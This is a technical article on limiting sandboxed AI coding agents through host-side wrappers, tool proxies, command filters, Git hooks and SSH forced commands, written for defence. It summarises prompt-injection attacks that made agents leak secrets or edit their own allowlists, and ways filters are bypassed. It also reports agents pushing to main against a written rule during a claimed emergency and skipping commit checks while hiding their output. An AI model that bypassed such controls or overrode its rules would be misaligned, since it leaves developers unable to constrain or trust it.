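# Host-side wrappers that give a sandboxed AI agent only part of a tool

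## What a host-side wrapper is and why it sits outside the sandbox

A host-side wrapper is a program that carries out a few chosen operations of a larger tool on behalf of an AI agent. The tool and the password or key it needs stay on a machine that the agent cannot modify. Engineers build wrappers because the tools agents need, such as mail clients, Git and cloud providers' command lines, can usually do far more than a task requires, and nobody can yet rely on an agent to use only the part it needs.

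An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way and defines a tool as an executable program with a fixed set of arguments, such as one that writes a file, sends an e-mail or runs a shell command. The agent's processes often run in a sandbox, which is a container, virtual machine or operating-system restriction that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. The host is the machine or service outside the sandbox. A credential is a password, key or token that lets anyone who has a copy act on a service.

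Most of this engineering responds to the threat of prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection works because the user's request and a web page's contents reach the model as one stream of text, and current models cannot reliably tell the instructions from the data. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, lists malicious repositories, pull requests and Git histories among the places where such text turns up. Coding agents run command-line tools with their user's permissions, so whoever steers the agent gets those permissions too. Asking the user to approve each action offers limited protection, because people get into the habit of approving without reading.

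Training the model to resist attacks isn't enough either. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a check that refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still lets an attacker through the other 1%. They want ordinary deterministic code around the model, and a wrapper is one form of it.

### The full client inside the sandbox

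GitHub hosts code repositories, along with numbered discussion threads called issues, where people report bugs. Its command-line client, gh, lets a user work with both from a terminal. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the bug in issue 12 and comment there when it has finished. The easiest setup is to install gh in the sandbox and log in.

According to GitHub's *gh auth login* manual page, the client stores the token from a login in the system's credential store, or in a plain text file if it finds no working store. The same page says that, for unattended use, the client can also read the token from an environment variable. Programs normally inherit such variables from the program that starts them. The token carries scopes, which are named bundles of permissions. The login command needs at least three, "repo", "read:org" and "gist", and according to *gh auth refresh*, a user cannot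 later remove these from the stored credential. The task needs only one issue and one comment, and all three scopes are much broader than that.

Any process in the sandbox can now use the client. That includes the agent's own commands, but also a test script or a package that the agent installed five minutes ago. Such a process can:

- read issue 12 and comment on it, which is the task;
- delete or rewrite the account's last comment, or comment in a different repository, because GitHub's *gh issue comment* lists options for all of these under the single command "comment";
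- run the client's other commands, such as those for pull requests and releases, as far as the token's scopes allow;
- print the token itself, for which the client has a built-in command that GitHub's *gh-auth-token* (2026) documents.

The last item is the worst because, if the sandbox has network access, the process can send the printed token elsewhere. Whoever receives it can then act as the developer until someone revokes it, even after the sandbox is deleted. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on Devin, a commercial coding agent. The attacker put instructions on a page that Devin would read, and Devin then used its shell or browser to send secrets from its environment to the attacker's server.

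### The same request through a wrapper

The developer now takes gh and the token out of the sandbox and runs a program on the host that offers two operations, "list issues" and "comment on issue". Inside the sandbox a shim takes the client's place. This is a small script, also called gh, which holds no token and only forwards calls. The comment on issue 12 then travels like this:

1. The model outputs a call to comment on issue 12, with the text of the comment.
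2. The agent's runtime starts the shim, which sends the name of the operation, the issue number and the text to the host.
3. The wrapper looks the operation up in its allowlist, a rule that permits only what it names. (A denylist permits everything except what it names.) It checks that the issue number is a whole number and that the text stays under a length limit. The request contains no repository name, because the developer wrote that into the wrapper's configuration.
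4. The wrapper attaches the token and sends the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub checks the token and posts the comment. The wrapper passes the result back to the shim, and from there it enters the model's input.

All the security checks run in the wrapper on the host, so they still apply if malicious code replaces the shim or bypasses it and contacts the wrapper directly.

An agent under an attacker's influence can still post false comments under the developer's name, whether one or hundreds. It can also copy anything readable in the sandbox into a comment, including unpublished source code, which would make it public if the repository is public. "List issues" returns text written by strangers, which can include prompt injections. Limiting the number of comments would help with the false comments, and a wrapper that accepts only issue 12 would help a little with all three problems. But no process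 in the sandbox can print the token, delete a comment, merge a pull request or access another repository.

All of this depends on what input the wrapper accepts for a comment. GitHub's own command has an option that reads the comment's text from a file. If the wrapper accepted any options the agent added, the agent could name a file on the host, and the wrapper would post that file's contents with its own access rights. A wrapper with two narrow operations avoids this because it takes only values (a number and a text), but whoever writes a wrapper that runs the real tool has to decide whether to allow each option.

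### Four places for a rule

The developer could have put the rule "only list issues and comment" in four places other than the host. The most important facts about each place are who can change the rule there and who holds the credential.

| Place | Form of the rule | Who can change or override it | Who holds the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A sentence in the agent's instructions | Anyone whose text reaches the model | The agent's environment |
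| The agent's environment | A filter on commands, or a settings file | Any process there with write access, often the agent's own | The agent's environment |
| The host | The wrapper's code and configuration | Whoever administers the host | The wrapper |
| The remote service | Permissions attached to the token | The account's owner, within the choices the service offers | Whichever side has the token |

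A rule in the prompt is a request to the model, which may not follow it. Pirch and colleagues examined the instruction files of several open-source agents and concluded that text the model reads later can bypass any security guidance in them, because only the model applies that guidance.

Rules in the agent's environment are real code, which is an improvement, but the processes they are supposed to restrain can reach that code and its settings. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could edit the settings file that held its allowlist of commands to run without asking, so a prompt injection could get it to add commands to the list. NVIDIA describes a different weakness, which is that a filter can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor what the resulting process does next, so attackers use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

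NVIDIA's approach is to enforce restrictions in the operating system, underneath every process in the sandbox. That works well for files and network addresses, but less well for issue 12, because at that level posting a comment and deleting one both look like an encrypted connection to GitHub. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss this problem as the "semantic gap" and say that a rule needs an interface where the meaning of a request is visible. A wrapper provides such an interface because each request arrives as a named operation.

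In one respect, the remote service is the best place to restrict the agent, since nothing in the sandbox or on the host can alter GitHub's own checks. But this only works for the permissions the service lets users choose. The ordinary login for gh, GitHub's command-line client, comes with three broad scopes. GitHub also issues fine-grained tokens that cover only certain resources, though the client's manual advises care when using them with gh. Where a service offers a narrow token, it makes sense to give that token to the wrapper, so that a bug in the wrapper exposes less.

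### When a wrapper binds

Putting a program on the host is not enough to restrict anything. A wrapper binds the agent only if all of these hold:

- the agent cannot alter the wrapper or its rules;
- the agent cannot read the wrapper's credential;
- the agent has no other route to the same resource.

The last condition is probably the easiest to miss. A developer may set up a careful wrapper for GitHub issues but leave a Git key in the sandbox, or a browser session still logged in to GitHub. Pirch and colleagues found a similar gap in IronClaw, an open-source agent designed with security as its main goal. IronClaw runs tools in a restricted runtime when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through a Model Context Protocol server, a common way to connect tools to agents. They write that a sandbox is "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated".

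An agent may be able to alter the wrapper without breaking into the host. NVIDIA warns that coding tools often run certain start-up commands outside the sandbox but read them from configuration files inside the agent's workspace. An agent that can write to those files can choose what runs on the host. A wrapper that loaded its allowlist from a shared folder would have the same weakness. The credential can also leak indirectly, for example in an error message that the wrapper copies back to the shim.

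Computer scientists worked out the theory behind these conditions for shared mainframes. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described protection as a wall around an object, with one door and a guard at the door. They also described the "protected subsystem", a set of programs and data. Only those programs can access the data, and outsiders can call the programs only at specified entry points. The GitHub wrapper is very nearly a protected subsystem, since it holds the token as its data and has two entry points.

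Two of their design principles apply directly to wrappers. One is complete mediation, which requires a check of authority on every access to every object. For a wrapper, this rules out the forgotten Git key. The checks must also hold during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and a wrapper that remembers an earlier approval must drop it when the permission changes. The wrapper also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which becomes important when several sandboxes share it.

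Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The agent should therefore get two operations instead of the whole client, and the wrapper should get a token for one repository and an ordinary user account on the host. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

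A related principle of theirs explains why wrappers use allowlists. When a rule that grants access is wrong, it tends to refuse something legitimate and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes access tends to let something through, and nobody may ever notice in normal use.

Of the two main principles, Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted least privilege among the staples of the profession and complete mediation among the ideas that "failed to thrive".

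Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. The app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare in advance which permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 of a project on GitLab, a service similar to GitHub. The right policy allows the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box, and no one can set this policy before the user has stated the task. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write at all. The researchers treat deriving such policies from a request as an open research problem. A wrapper with a fixed list of operations avoids this problem, but the list has to serve many tasks, so it grants slightly more access than each one needs.

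### The confused deputy

A wrapper can meet all three conditions and still do harm with its own authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could give the compiler there the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to any file in its own directory, so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The write succeeded because the compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

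Hardy explains why having the compiler check file names would not solve the problem. The directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate reasons to send output there. Checking only for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the check whenever a new one appeared. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses only that capability when it writes the user's output.

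A host-side wrapper is deliberately a deputy, since it exists to use a token that its caller lacks. Hardy's story therefore applies to every value in a request that names something, such as a file, repository or web address. The wrapper must not open that thing with authority the caller was never meant to use. For the file option of GitHub's comment command, for example, the shim can read the file inside the sandbox, under the sandbox's own limits, and send the contents, so the wrapper never opens a path that the agent chose.

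### Hiding a credential and narrowing its use

Moving the token to the host does not by itself limit what the agent can do with it. NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets in a way that keeps them from the agent. A program on the host could do only this, by attaching the token to every request that the sandbox sends to GitHub. An attacker could then no longer steal the token from the sandbox, so their access would end when the sandbox does. But while the sandbox is running, the agent could still delete comments and merge pull requests.

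Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Text in a GitHub issue led the agent to an attacker's page, and from there to another website where the user was already logged in. The agent copied the user's personal details from the settings page and pasted them into a form the attacker controlled. The attacker didn't need to steal a password because the agent could use the user's open session.

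Pirch and colleagues attacked four open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), each in its own virtual machine and mostly with the recommended default settings. They counted an attack as successful if it reached its goal within three attempts. They managed to harvest stored credentials only from OpenClaw, but on all four agents they succeeded in sending messages to people the agent was not authorised to contact. In the messaging test, they first tried to reuse the agent's credentials and otherwise got the agent to send the message itself, so they could succeed without stealing a key. The attack worked even on NemoClaw, which keeps credentials where the agent has no direct access to them. Testing four systems with a best-of-three rule cannot establish a failure rate, but it does show that attackers can sometimes get an agent to use a credential that is hidden from it.

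A developer could also limit what a token permits but still leave it in the sandbox. For example, the token might only allow reading and writing issues in one repository. A thief who copied it could read and write those issues from anywhere, and the developer would have to notice the theft and revoke the token.

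## Written instructions and filters inside the agent's environment

A rule in the prompt takes almost no effort to write, so it is often the first control a developer tries. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models break such a rule and compared the rule with a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that controls which tools the agent can use.

### A written allowlist against a proxy

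Uppala assembled a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services, including GitHub, Slack and the payment company Stripe. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) format, and each is tagged with a domain, such as payments, identity or analytics. In every task, the agent's role permits tools from only one domain, but at least part of the request requires a tool from another.

The test used 200 tasks, 50 of each of four kinds. In the first kind, the user asks for the forbidden operation outright, and in the second, the user only implies it. In the third, the user claims special authority, as when a self-described CFO tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. In the fourth, the user begins with a harmless request and adds a forbidden step.

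Each model received between 71 and 182 tools at once and worked under three conditions. In the first, it had the tools of both domains and no guidance. In the second, it had the same tools and a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that named every permitted tool and forbade all others. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden domain's tools from the list before the model received it. Uppala measures the unauthorised invocation rate (UIR), the share of tasks in which the model picks a tool from the forbidden domain.

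| Model | UIR with no rule | UIR with a written allowlist | UIR behind the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written allowlist worked well on Llama and badly on Qwen. The 95% confidence intervals (1.8–7.7% for Llama, 30.5–43.9% for Qwen) are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference. Claims of authority were the most effective kind of request against Haiku, succeeding 96% of the time with no rule and 22% with the allowlist. On Qwen, requests that only implied the forbidden operation succeeded slightly more often with the allowlist (58%) than without it (52%), but the difference is only three tasks.

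These rates probably overstate the problem for Haiku, because Uppala required the models to call a tool on every task, so they could not refuse. A further test removed that requirement and included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the written allowlist, Haiku made no call for 99% of those requests, Qwen for 35% and Llama for 13%. Uppala does not report how many of the remaining calls went to forbidden tools.

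All three models are also small, and two of them date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest agents of 2026. There is less evidence about those agents. On the developer blog of Karakun (2026), a programmer tested a written rule requiring a coding agent to make changes through a pull request (a proposal that someone can review before it takes effect) and not push directly to the main branch. The agent obeyed on a routine task. When the programmer then told it that production was down and the team was blocked, it pushed straight to main in 2 of 7 runs. Each of those pushes was a correct repair, made after the agent had read the rule and decided that the emergency justified an exception.

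Seven runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show one way a rule can fail without an attacker. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to stop AI agents from bypassing pre-commit hooks* also describes a bug report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had skipped a project's automatic checks on six commits in a row while running the model Opus 4.6, despite written instructions and explicit deny rules.

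### What the proxy's 0% rests on

When an agent requests a list of tools from Uppala's proxy, it presents a signed token that identifies its role. The proxy verifies the signature, looks up the role's permitted domains in a policy file, and returns only tools with a matching tag. When the agent later calls a tool, the proxy checks the role against the tool's tag again before passing the call on.

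Most of the security comes from checking each call. Hiding a tool keeps the model from choosing it off the list, but the model can still output the tool's name by mistake or because an attacker's text supplied it. Other code with the agent's token could also send a call without requesting the list.

Hiding tools saves space. Uppala estimates that a written allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to every request. In a test on a single machine, the proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list.

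Success rates on permitted work also differed between the proxy and the written allowlist. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama succeeded on 82.1% behind the proxy and 77.9% with the allowlist, while Qwen succeeded on 48.6% behind the proxy and 60.7% with the allowlist. The proxy refused no legitimate calls, so Uppala attributes the differences to the models choosing from different lists of tools. Haiku's success rate stayed below 20% in every condition.

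The 0% follows from the design, as Uppala states. A model that must pick from a list cannot pick what the list leaves out, and this would be true of any model. But the benchmark counts choices from a list, so it does not test the check at the call against an attacker. The guarantee also depends on some assumptions:

- Whoever issues the tokens is trustworthy, and no attacker has the signing key. With that key, an attacker could claim any role.
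- Nobody has tampered with the registry, for example by adding a tool with a malicious description.
- The agent cannot hand the task to another agent that has broader permissions.

Like any wrapper, the proxy must also be the only route to the tools. A UIR of 0% means only that no agent left its domain, so an agent with a payments role could still refund the wrong customer.

Uppala compared the proxy with prompts but not with filters in the agent's own environment, and such filters could do as well on this benchmark. In Claude Code, for example, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's input, according to Anthropic's documentation. Such a rule should also score 0% here, because the model would have no forbidden tool to pick. The experiment supports enforcing access rules in code, but it doesn't show whether that code should run on the host or beside the agent.

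### Commands as text

Filters are harder to write for a shell than for other tools, because a shell can start any program. Claude Code's permission rules for shell commands compare the text of a command with a pattern, and this comparison is their weakness. Anthropic emphasises that Claude Code, not the model, applies the rules, so instructions in a prompt cannot change what a rule permits.

Evaneos' *agent-callable* (2026) is a command filter that grew out of kubectl-readonly, a wrapper that permitted only read operations in kubectl, the command-line client of the container system Kubernetes. The project began with the problem of letting Claude Code run such operations without asking. A developer can write a rule that allows commands beginning with "kubectl get". That rule matches `kubectl get pod` but not `kubectl -c foobar get pod`, because an option comes before the subcommand, although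 the subcommand is still "get". The rule is also too coarse, since it treats everything that "kubectl get" can retrieve alike.

A deny rule that misses a command does not block it, while an allow rule with the same gap only causes an unnecessary prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a deny rule for commands that begin with "git push", which does not match a push with an option between those two words. Anthropic writes that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

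The documentation also shows how much work it takes to narrow the gap. Claude Code splits compound commands at operators such as `&&` and checks each part. It strips a fixed set of prefixes, such as `timeout`, that run another command. It always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters because it does not analyze beyond that length. Since version 2.1.257 it has checked the files that a command takes as redirected input, and since 2.1.269 the files that `tee` writes.

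An older version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documentation included an example rule that allowed any command starting with "git" and ending with "main". Claude Code now warns about that rule at startup because the wildcard in the middle also matches Git's options, including one that makes Git run another program.

agent-callable parses the command instead of comparing its beginning. Before Claude Code runs a shell command, a hook (here, a program that Claude Code starts before each tool call) passes the command to the filter, which breaks it down into a tree of pipes, loops, conditions and the individual commands inside them. If everything in the tree is acceptable, the command runs without a prompt. If not, the hook does nothing and the user gets Claude Code's normal prompt.

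agent-callable checks a single command against rules for the tool it runs. It has separate rules for the subcommands and options of more than a dozen tools, including kubectl, Git and gh. Commands that change a remote service or make lasting changes to a tool's configuration need the user's approval, while commands that only read data or write local copies do not. In the GitHub example, the agent could read issue 12 without approval, but the user would be prompted to approve the comment.

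The filter checks compound commands less strictly. A loop may run `kubectl get pods -n $ns`, where the value of `$ns` is unknown until the loop runs, so for compound commands the filter validates only the command names. It does not approve shell built-ins that run text as code, such as `eval`, or commands whose names come from variables. It also limits where a command can redirect its output.

Evaneos built this to reduce approval prompts, and advises users to treat it "as a convenience layer, not as a security boundary". That is a reasonable goal, because if people approve prompts without reading them, filtering out the harmless ones may lead them to read the rest more carefully. Using the hook is no worse than clicking "yes" to every prompt, but if it approves a harmful command, the user never sees a prompt for it.

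Its default configuration permits test runners such as pytest, and a test can run any code. Karakun's programmer learned this from an accident. Claude Code, using the model Opus 5, had written a script to tidy a configuration file and then a unit test that imported the script. The import ran the script, which cloned two repositories, wrote broken configuration to both and pushed it to their main branches.

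The agent tried to undo the change from copies that held only the latest commit. Git had no earlier version to return to, so the reversal deleted every file, 151 in one repository and 723 in the other. The agent later restored them from full copies. Claude Code had been running in a mode in which a second model judges whether each command is safe, and that model approved them all. Each command looked ordinary because a command that runs a test doesn't show that the test will push.

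### Search-path shims and Git hooks

A filter can also act when a program starts, regardless of the command text that led to it. When a process calls a program by name, the operating system looks for it in a list of directories called the search path. In the GitHub example, the shim found there only forwards calls to the host. Some developers instead install shims that check each call and, if the call is allowed, start the real program in the same environment.

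solomonneas.dev's *Sandbox Shims* has templates for this. Its Git shim passes seven subcommands to the real Git, including `status`, `diff` and `log`, and refuses everything else with an error. Other shims refuse network tools such as `curl` and `ssh` altogether. They work for any agent and for any script that calls these programs by name.

The Git template is an allowlist, which is the safer form, but it checks only the first word. One of the seven permitted words is `branch`, which can also delete branches. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook offers a denylist shim that forwards every Git command unless it finds the option that skips a project's automatic checks.

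Both guides acknowledge that a script can bypass the shim by calling the real program by its full path. A process can also change its own search path. solomonneas.dev calls shims a "cheap front door" and recommends backing them with operating system permissions.

Git hooks are harder to bypass by accident. A Git hook is a program that Git runs at a set point, such as just before a push. After the accident, Karakun's programmer wrote a pre-push hook, which runs whenever the `git` command pushes, even if the push comes from a script several processes removed from the agent. The hook looks for environment variables that Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, set in the commands they run. If it finds one, it refuses pushes to main. Otherwise it does nothing, so the programmer can still push by hand.

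The programmer ran the emergency scenario six more times with the hook in place. Each time the agent pushed its repair to a separate branch and stopped for approval. The agent could have overridden the hook by setting a variable that the programmer had reserved for human use. It never did so in twelve further runs, even when the prompt gave it full authority and said the programmer was on a flight. Eighteen runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%, and none of these runs involved a prompt injection.

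Git also has an option to skip the hook and a setting that makes it look for hooks in another folder. A program that pushes through a Git library instead of the `git` command never runs the hook. The programmer describes the design as conventions that a deliberate act can get around.

If a developer builds one of these filters into a sandbox image, the agent's processes have these options:

| Filter | Can they reach the real program another way? | Can they edit the filter? | Can they read the credential? |
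|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and hooks in the agent's program | Yes, from inside a script | Yes, if they can write to its settings | Yes, if it is in the sandbox |
| Search-path shim | Yes, by its full path | Yes, unless another account owns the file | Yes, if it is in the sandbox |
| Git hook | Yes, by skipping the hook or using a library | Yes, unless another account owns the file or the sandbox protects it | Yes, if it is in the sandbox |

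A developer can stop the agent from editing the shim or hook by making an administrator's account its owner in the image and running the agent under an ordinary account. Some sandboxes protect hooks directly. Zed, for example, a code editor with a built-in agent, protects Git's metadata even when the user approves unrestricted writes to the rest of the disk. These protections don't help if a process can bypass the filter.

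Protecting the credential is harder, because in all three cases the real program runs in the sandbox and needs the credential there. solomonneas.dev recommends starting the agent with almost no environment variables, which removes any tokens stored in them. However, its example keeps the path of the user's home directory, where command-line tools often store credentials in files. Varlock's *Sandboxing*, a guide from the maker of a credential proxy, says that a sandbox without such a proxy often still gives access to real keys, through settings files or openings to the system's key store. Varlock has a commercial interest in this claim, but it also acknowledges that a determined agent can evade Varlock's own checks inside the agent's environment by starting a process that they don't monitor.

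### The objection to command allowlists

If filters in the sandbox have so many gaps, a developer might do better without them, as Grida's *Agent sandbox wrap* argues. Grida, which makes design software with a built-in agent, removed the agent's command allowlist and called such lists "friction wearing the texture of safety".

Grida argues that the list controls nothing that the sandbox doesn't already control better. An operating-system sandbox lets its processes start any program, and every program they start inherits the same limits on files and network addresses. A Python interpreter in the sandbox can therefore reach exactly what the file-listing command `ls` can reach. Grida adds that a list meant to permit only safe commands fails as soon as it includes one command that can run other code or read arbitrary files, as version-control tools and many search tools can. Such a list still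 blocks legitimate work.

theagenticguy's *Shell Tool*, the documentation of a command runner for a code-analysis agent, is a good example of such a list. It refuses `curl` because the program is not on its allowlist, and it refuses `git push` because that subcommand writes. But the allowlist includes Python, Node and the build tool make. A Python program can open its own network connections and start other programs, so the two refusals stop only the most direct form of each action. The documentation nevertheless calls this validation "the security boundary", and commands that pass it run with all of the agent's permissions.

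Grida is right about expressive commands, but the claim that a list adds nothing to a sandbox is too strong. Grida's own list hid two gaps in its sandbox. The whole home directory was writable, and the file holding the user's keys for AI services was readable because the program that runs the agent has to read it. According to Grida, no command on the old list could print the keys. Once the agent could run any command, each command needed its own, stricter sandbox.

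Grida shipped the change before that stricter sandbox was in place. In the meantime, it relied on checking a command's arguments for forbidden paths. Grida writes that an unrestricted shell can trivially defeat this check.

A sandbox also gives little protection to the files the agent is supposed to work on. In *Limit auto-sandbox commands*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user complains that with the sandbox on, the agent can run commands that aren't on the allowlist, including ones that delete workspace files. Some of those files may have no copy in Git. A sandbox can't prevent these deletions if it has to let the agent write to the workspace. A command filter would catch the obvious delete commands, but not every deletion.

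Grida keeps a denylist of secret files that the agent may not read. This list fails open, because the agent can read any secret that someone forgets to list. Saltzer and Schroeder described this weakness of denylists, but Grida mistakenly argues that its denylist fails safe, whereas a command allowlist fails open.

### Services that need a credential

The most important reply to Grida is that a sandbox cannot distinguish harmless from harmful uses of a service the agent has credentials for. For example, it cannot tell posting a GitHub comment from deleting one. A command filter has the information to do this, because the operation appears in the command.

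Grida lists among its design's remaining risks that the sandbox does not assess intent and that data can leave through any permitted host. Something other than the sandbox therefore has to check operations on GitHub.

An agent can still bypass a filter inside the sandbox. If the token is in the sandbox, an agent allowed to run Python can read the token and send GitHub a request to delete a comment without starting gh. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove every interpreter, build tool and test runner, which would leave a coding agent able to do very little coding.

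With a host-side wrapper, Python in the sandbox can still run any code, but that code can request only the GitHub operations the wrapper offers. Those operations run outside the sandbox, so Grida's argument that the sandbox already covers everything doesn't apply. Its argument about expressive commands applies even more strongly, because if a wrapper permits a command that can run other code, that code runs on the host.

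Grida's later document *Execution authority* takes a similar position. It distinguishes a "structured capability", an operation the host designs with limited inputs and effects, from "raw execution", in which the model chooses a command, a script or an unrestricted web address. The distinction depends on who chooses the inputs that carry authority. A function that fetches web pages counts as raw execution if the model can supply any address, but as a structured capability if the host checks each address, including every redirect, against existing permissions.

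The same document requires credentials to stay with the component that owns them. Grida's *Desktop agent authority* replaced the page with the original objection to allowlists, and it does not argue against them.

### What filters inside the environment do well

Most of the failures in this section happened because an agent made a mistake or overrode a rule for a reason it judged good, not because of an attack. Filters work much better against these failures than against attacks, because the agent usually isn't trying to bypass them. Karakun's hook would have stopped the test that pushed to main, since the script used the ordinary `git` command. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* applies the same idea to ten coding agents. It checks every shell command against a common set of rules, so protection does not depend on the model following an instruction.

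But an agent sometimes looks for a way round even without an attacker. In the bug report about Opus 4.6, the agent also set files aside with another Git command and suppressed the checks' output. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook therefore recommends running the same checks again on a server, where the agent can't skip them.

Filters can also use information that a wrapper on the host may not have. Karakun's hook uses the local repository's history to check whether a push would discard commits that the branch never included. A wrapper for GitHub issues doesn't have that history, and it isn't involved when an agent deletes a file in its own workspace. Filters and sandboxes also complement each other, which is why Anthropic recommends using both. fohte's *runok*, another command filter, combines its rules with operating-system restrictions on files and the network.

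Another advantage of filters is quick feedback. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, when a hook in Claude Code blocks an edit to a protected file, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. A wrapper can also return a reason, but only once a request reaches it, while a filter can stop a bad commit before the agent builds more work on top of it.

Filters can also keep a log. The solomonneas.dev shims can record each refused command with the time, which helps reconstruct what an agent tried to do. agent-callable can log refused commands, approved ones or both, and it can mask passwords and tokens in commands, which an unmasked log may expose. A process with write access can alter a log inside the environment, just as it can alter the filter. Calls that bypass the filter leave no entry, so an empty log does not prove that the agent tried nothing.

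## An SSH key that can reach only chosen commands

A process can bypass a filter in its own environment by running the real program directly or reading the program's credential. ssh-restricted-dispatcher, which the vxlabs blog presented in May 2026, keeps the program, its credential and everything else it needs on a home server. An agent in a container can use only selected functions of that server, such as sending e-mail. The agent connects over SSH, the standard protocol for running commands on another computer through an encrypted connection. The restriction comes from forced commands, an SSH feature that administrators have used for more than twenty years.

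### Forced commands

An SSH client usually logs in by proving that it holds a private key whose matching public key is listed in the server's `authorized_keys` file. By default, a trusted key lets its owner run any command on the server, even if the owner needs only a few, according to Debian's manual for *authprogs*, an older tool for restricting such keys.

An administrator can narrow this by writing options in front of the public key. OpenBSD's *sshd*, the manual of the widely used OpenSSH server, describes a `command` option that names a single command. The server runs that command whenever a client logs in with the key, and ignores whatever command the client sent. This also applies when the client asks for an interactive shell or a file transfer. The line for an agent's key might look like this, with the key shortened:

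```
restrict,command="/usr/local/bin/dispatcher" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... sandbox
```

The server stores the text of the client's request in the environment variable `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`. The forced command can read this variable and act as a dispatcher, a program that treats the request as data and selects which of several operations to carry out.

The `restrict` option is there because SSH can forward network connections as well as run commands. With forwarding, the server connects to another address on the client's behalf. According to the manual, a client with a forced command can still request forwarding unless the key's options prohibit it. On a home server, this could let the agent reach the router's settings page or a database that accepts only local connections, without going through the dispatcher.

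The `restrict` option turns off all forwarding, interactive terminals and a start-up script in the account's home directory, and it will include any restrictions OpenSSH adds later. Listing the restrictions one by one is riskier because one may be left out. *Scoped privileged-command key (SSH forced-command allowlist)*, a guide that an AI agent wrote in August 2026 for servers that run virtual machines, lists four but omits the one that disables the start-up script.

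Two tools applied the same idea long before AI agents. Joe Smith's *rrsync* (2004) is a forced command that limits a key to copying files with rsync inside one directory. The rsync manual includes a read-only example. Git's git-shell restricts a whole account instead of one key. An administrator makes it the account's login shell, and it then runs only the server's side of Git operations such as pushing and pulling. The administrator can add other commands by putting programs in a folder called `git-shell-commands`, so git-shell can also act as a simple dispatcher.

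A forced command restricts the client only as much as the program it starts does. In the *Containarium SSH Sandbox Example* from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, logging in with the agent's key always starts a Model Context Protocol server, and one of that server's tools runs shell commands. This is reasonable there because the key leads into a sandbox, but on a home server the same tool would undo the restriction. *Restrict SSH*, the page for an older wrapper, warns that the wrapper is useless if a permitted program can start a shell.

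The agent does hold one credential in this design, the private SSH key. An attacker who copies it can call the same functions from any machine that can reach the server. OpenSSH's `from` option limits the addresses that may use the key, and `expiry-time` sets a date after which the server refuses it. Creating a new key for the dispatcher is also important, since the owner's usual key probably opens much more. *Sandboxing coding agents* describes setting up a separate program to hold keys for signing Git commits for the same reason. Forwarding the usual program into the sandbox would have let the coding agent use everything its keys open.

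### From the shim to a Python function

Suppose a long job in the container has finished, and the agent should tell the server's owner by e-mail. The request takes this route:

1. The model outputs a shell command that runs the shim with the word `sendmail` and the text of the message.
2. The shim starts the SSH client with the agent's key and passes the request on.
3. The server recognises the key, stores the request in `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND` and starts the dispatcher.
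4. The dispatcher splits the request into words and looks up the first one in a table of permitted functions. If the word is missing from the table, the dispatcher stops with an error.
5. The dispatcher calls the matching Python function with the remaining words as arguments. The function checks its input and gives the message to the server's mail program.
6. SSH carries the output and exit status back to the shim, and the agent's runtime adds them to the model's input.

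The core of such a dispatcher takes only a few lines. This is a sketch of the technique and not vxlabs' own code:

```python
COMMANDS = {"help": show_help, "sendmail": sendmail}

words = shlex.split(os.environ.get("SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND", ""))
if not words or words[0] not in COMMANDS:
    sys.exit("unknown command")
COMMANDS[words[0]](*words[1:])
```

The table is an allowlist, so the agent can't call a function the developer left out, even one in the same file. A dispatcher that searched all of the program's functions for a matching name would lack this protection.

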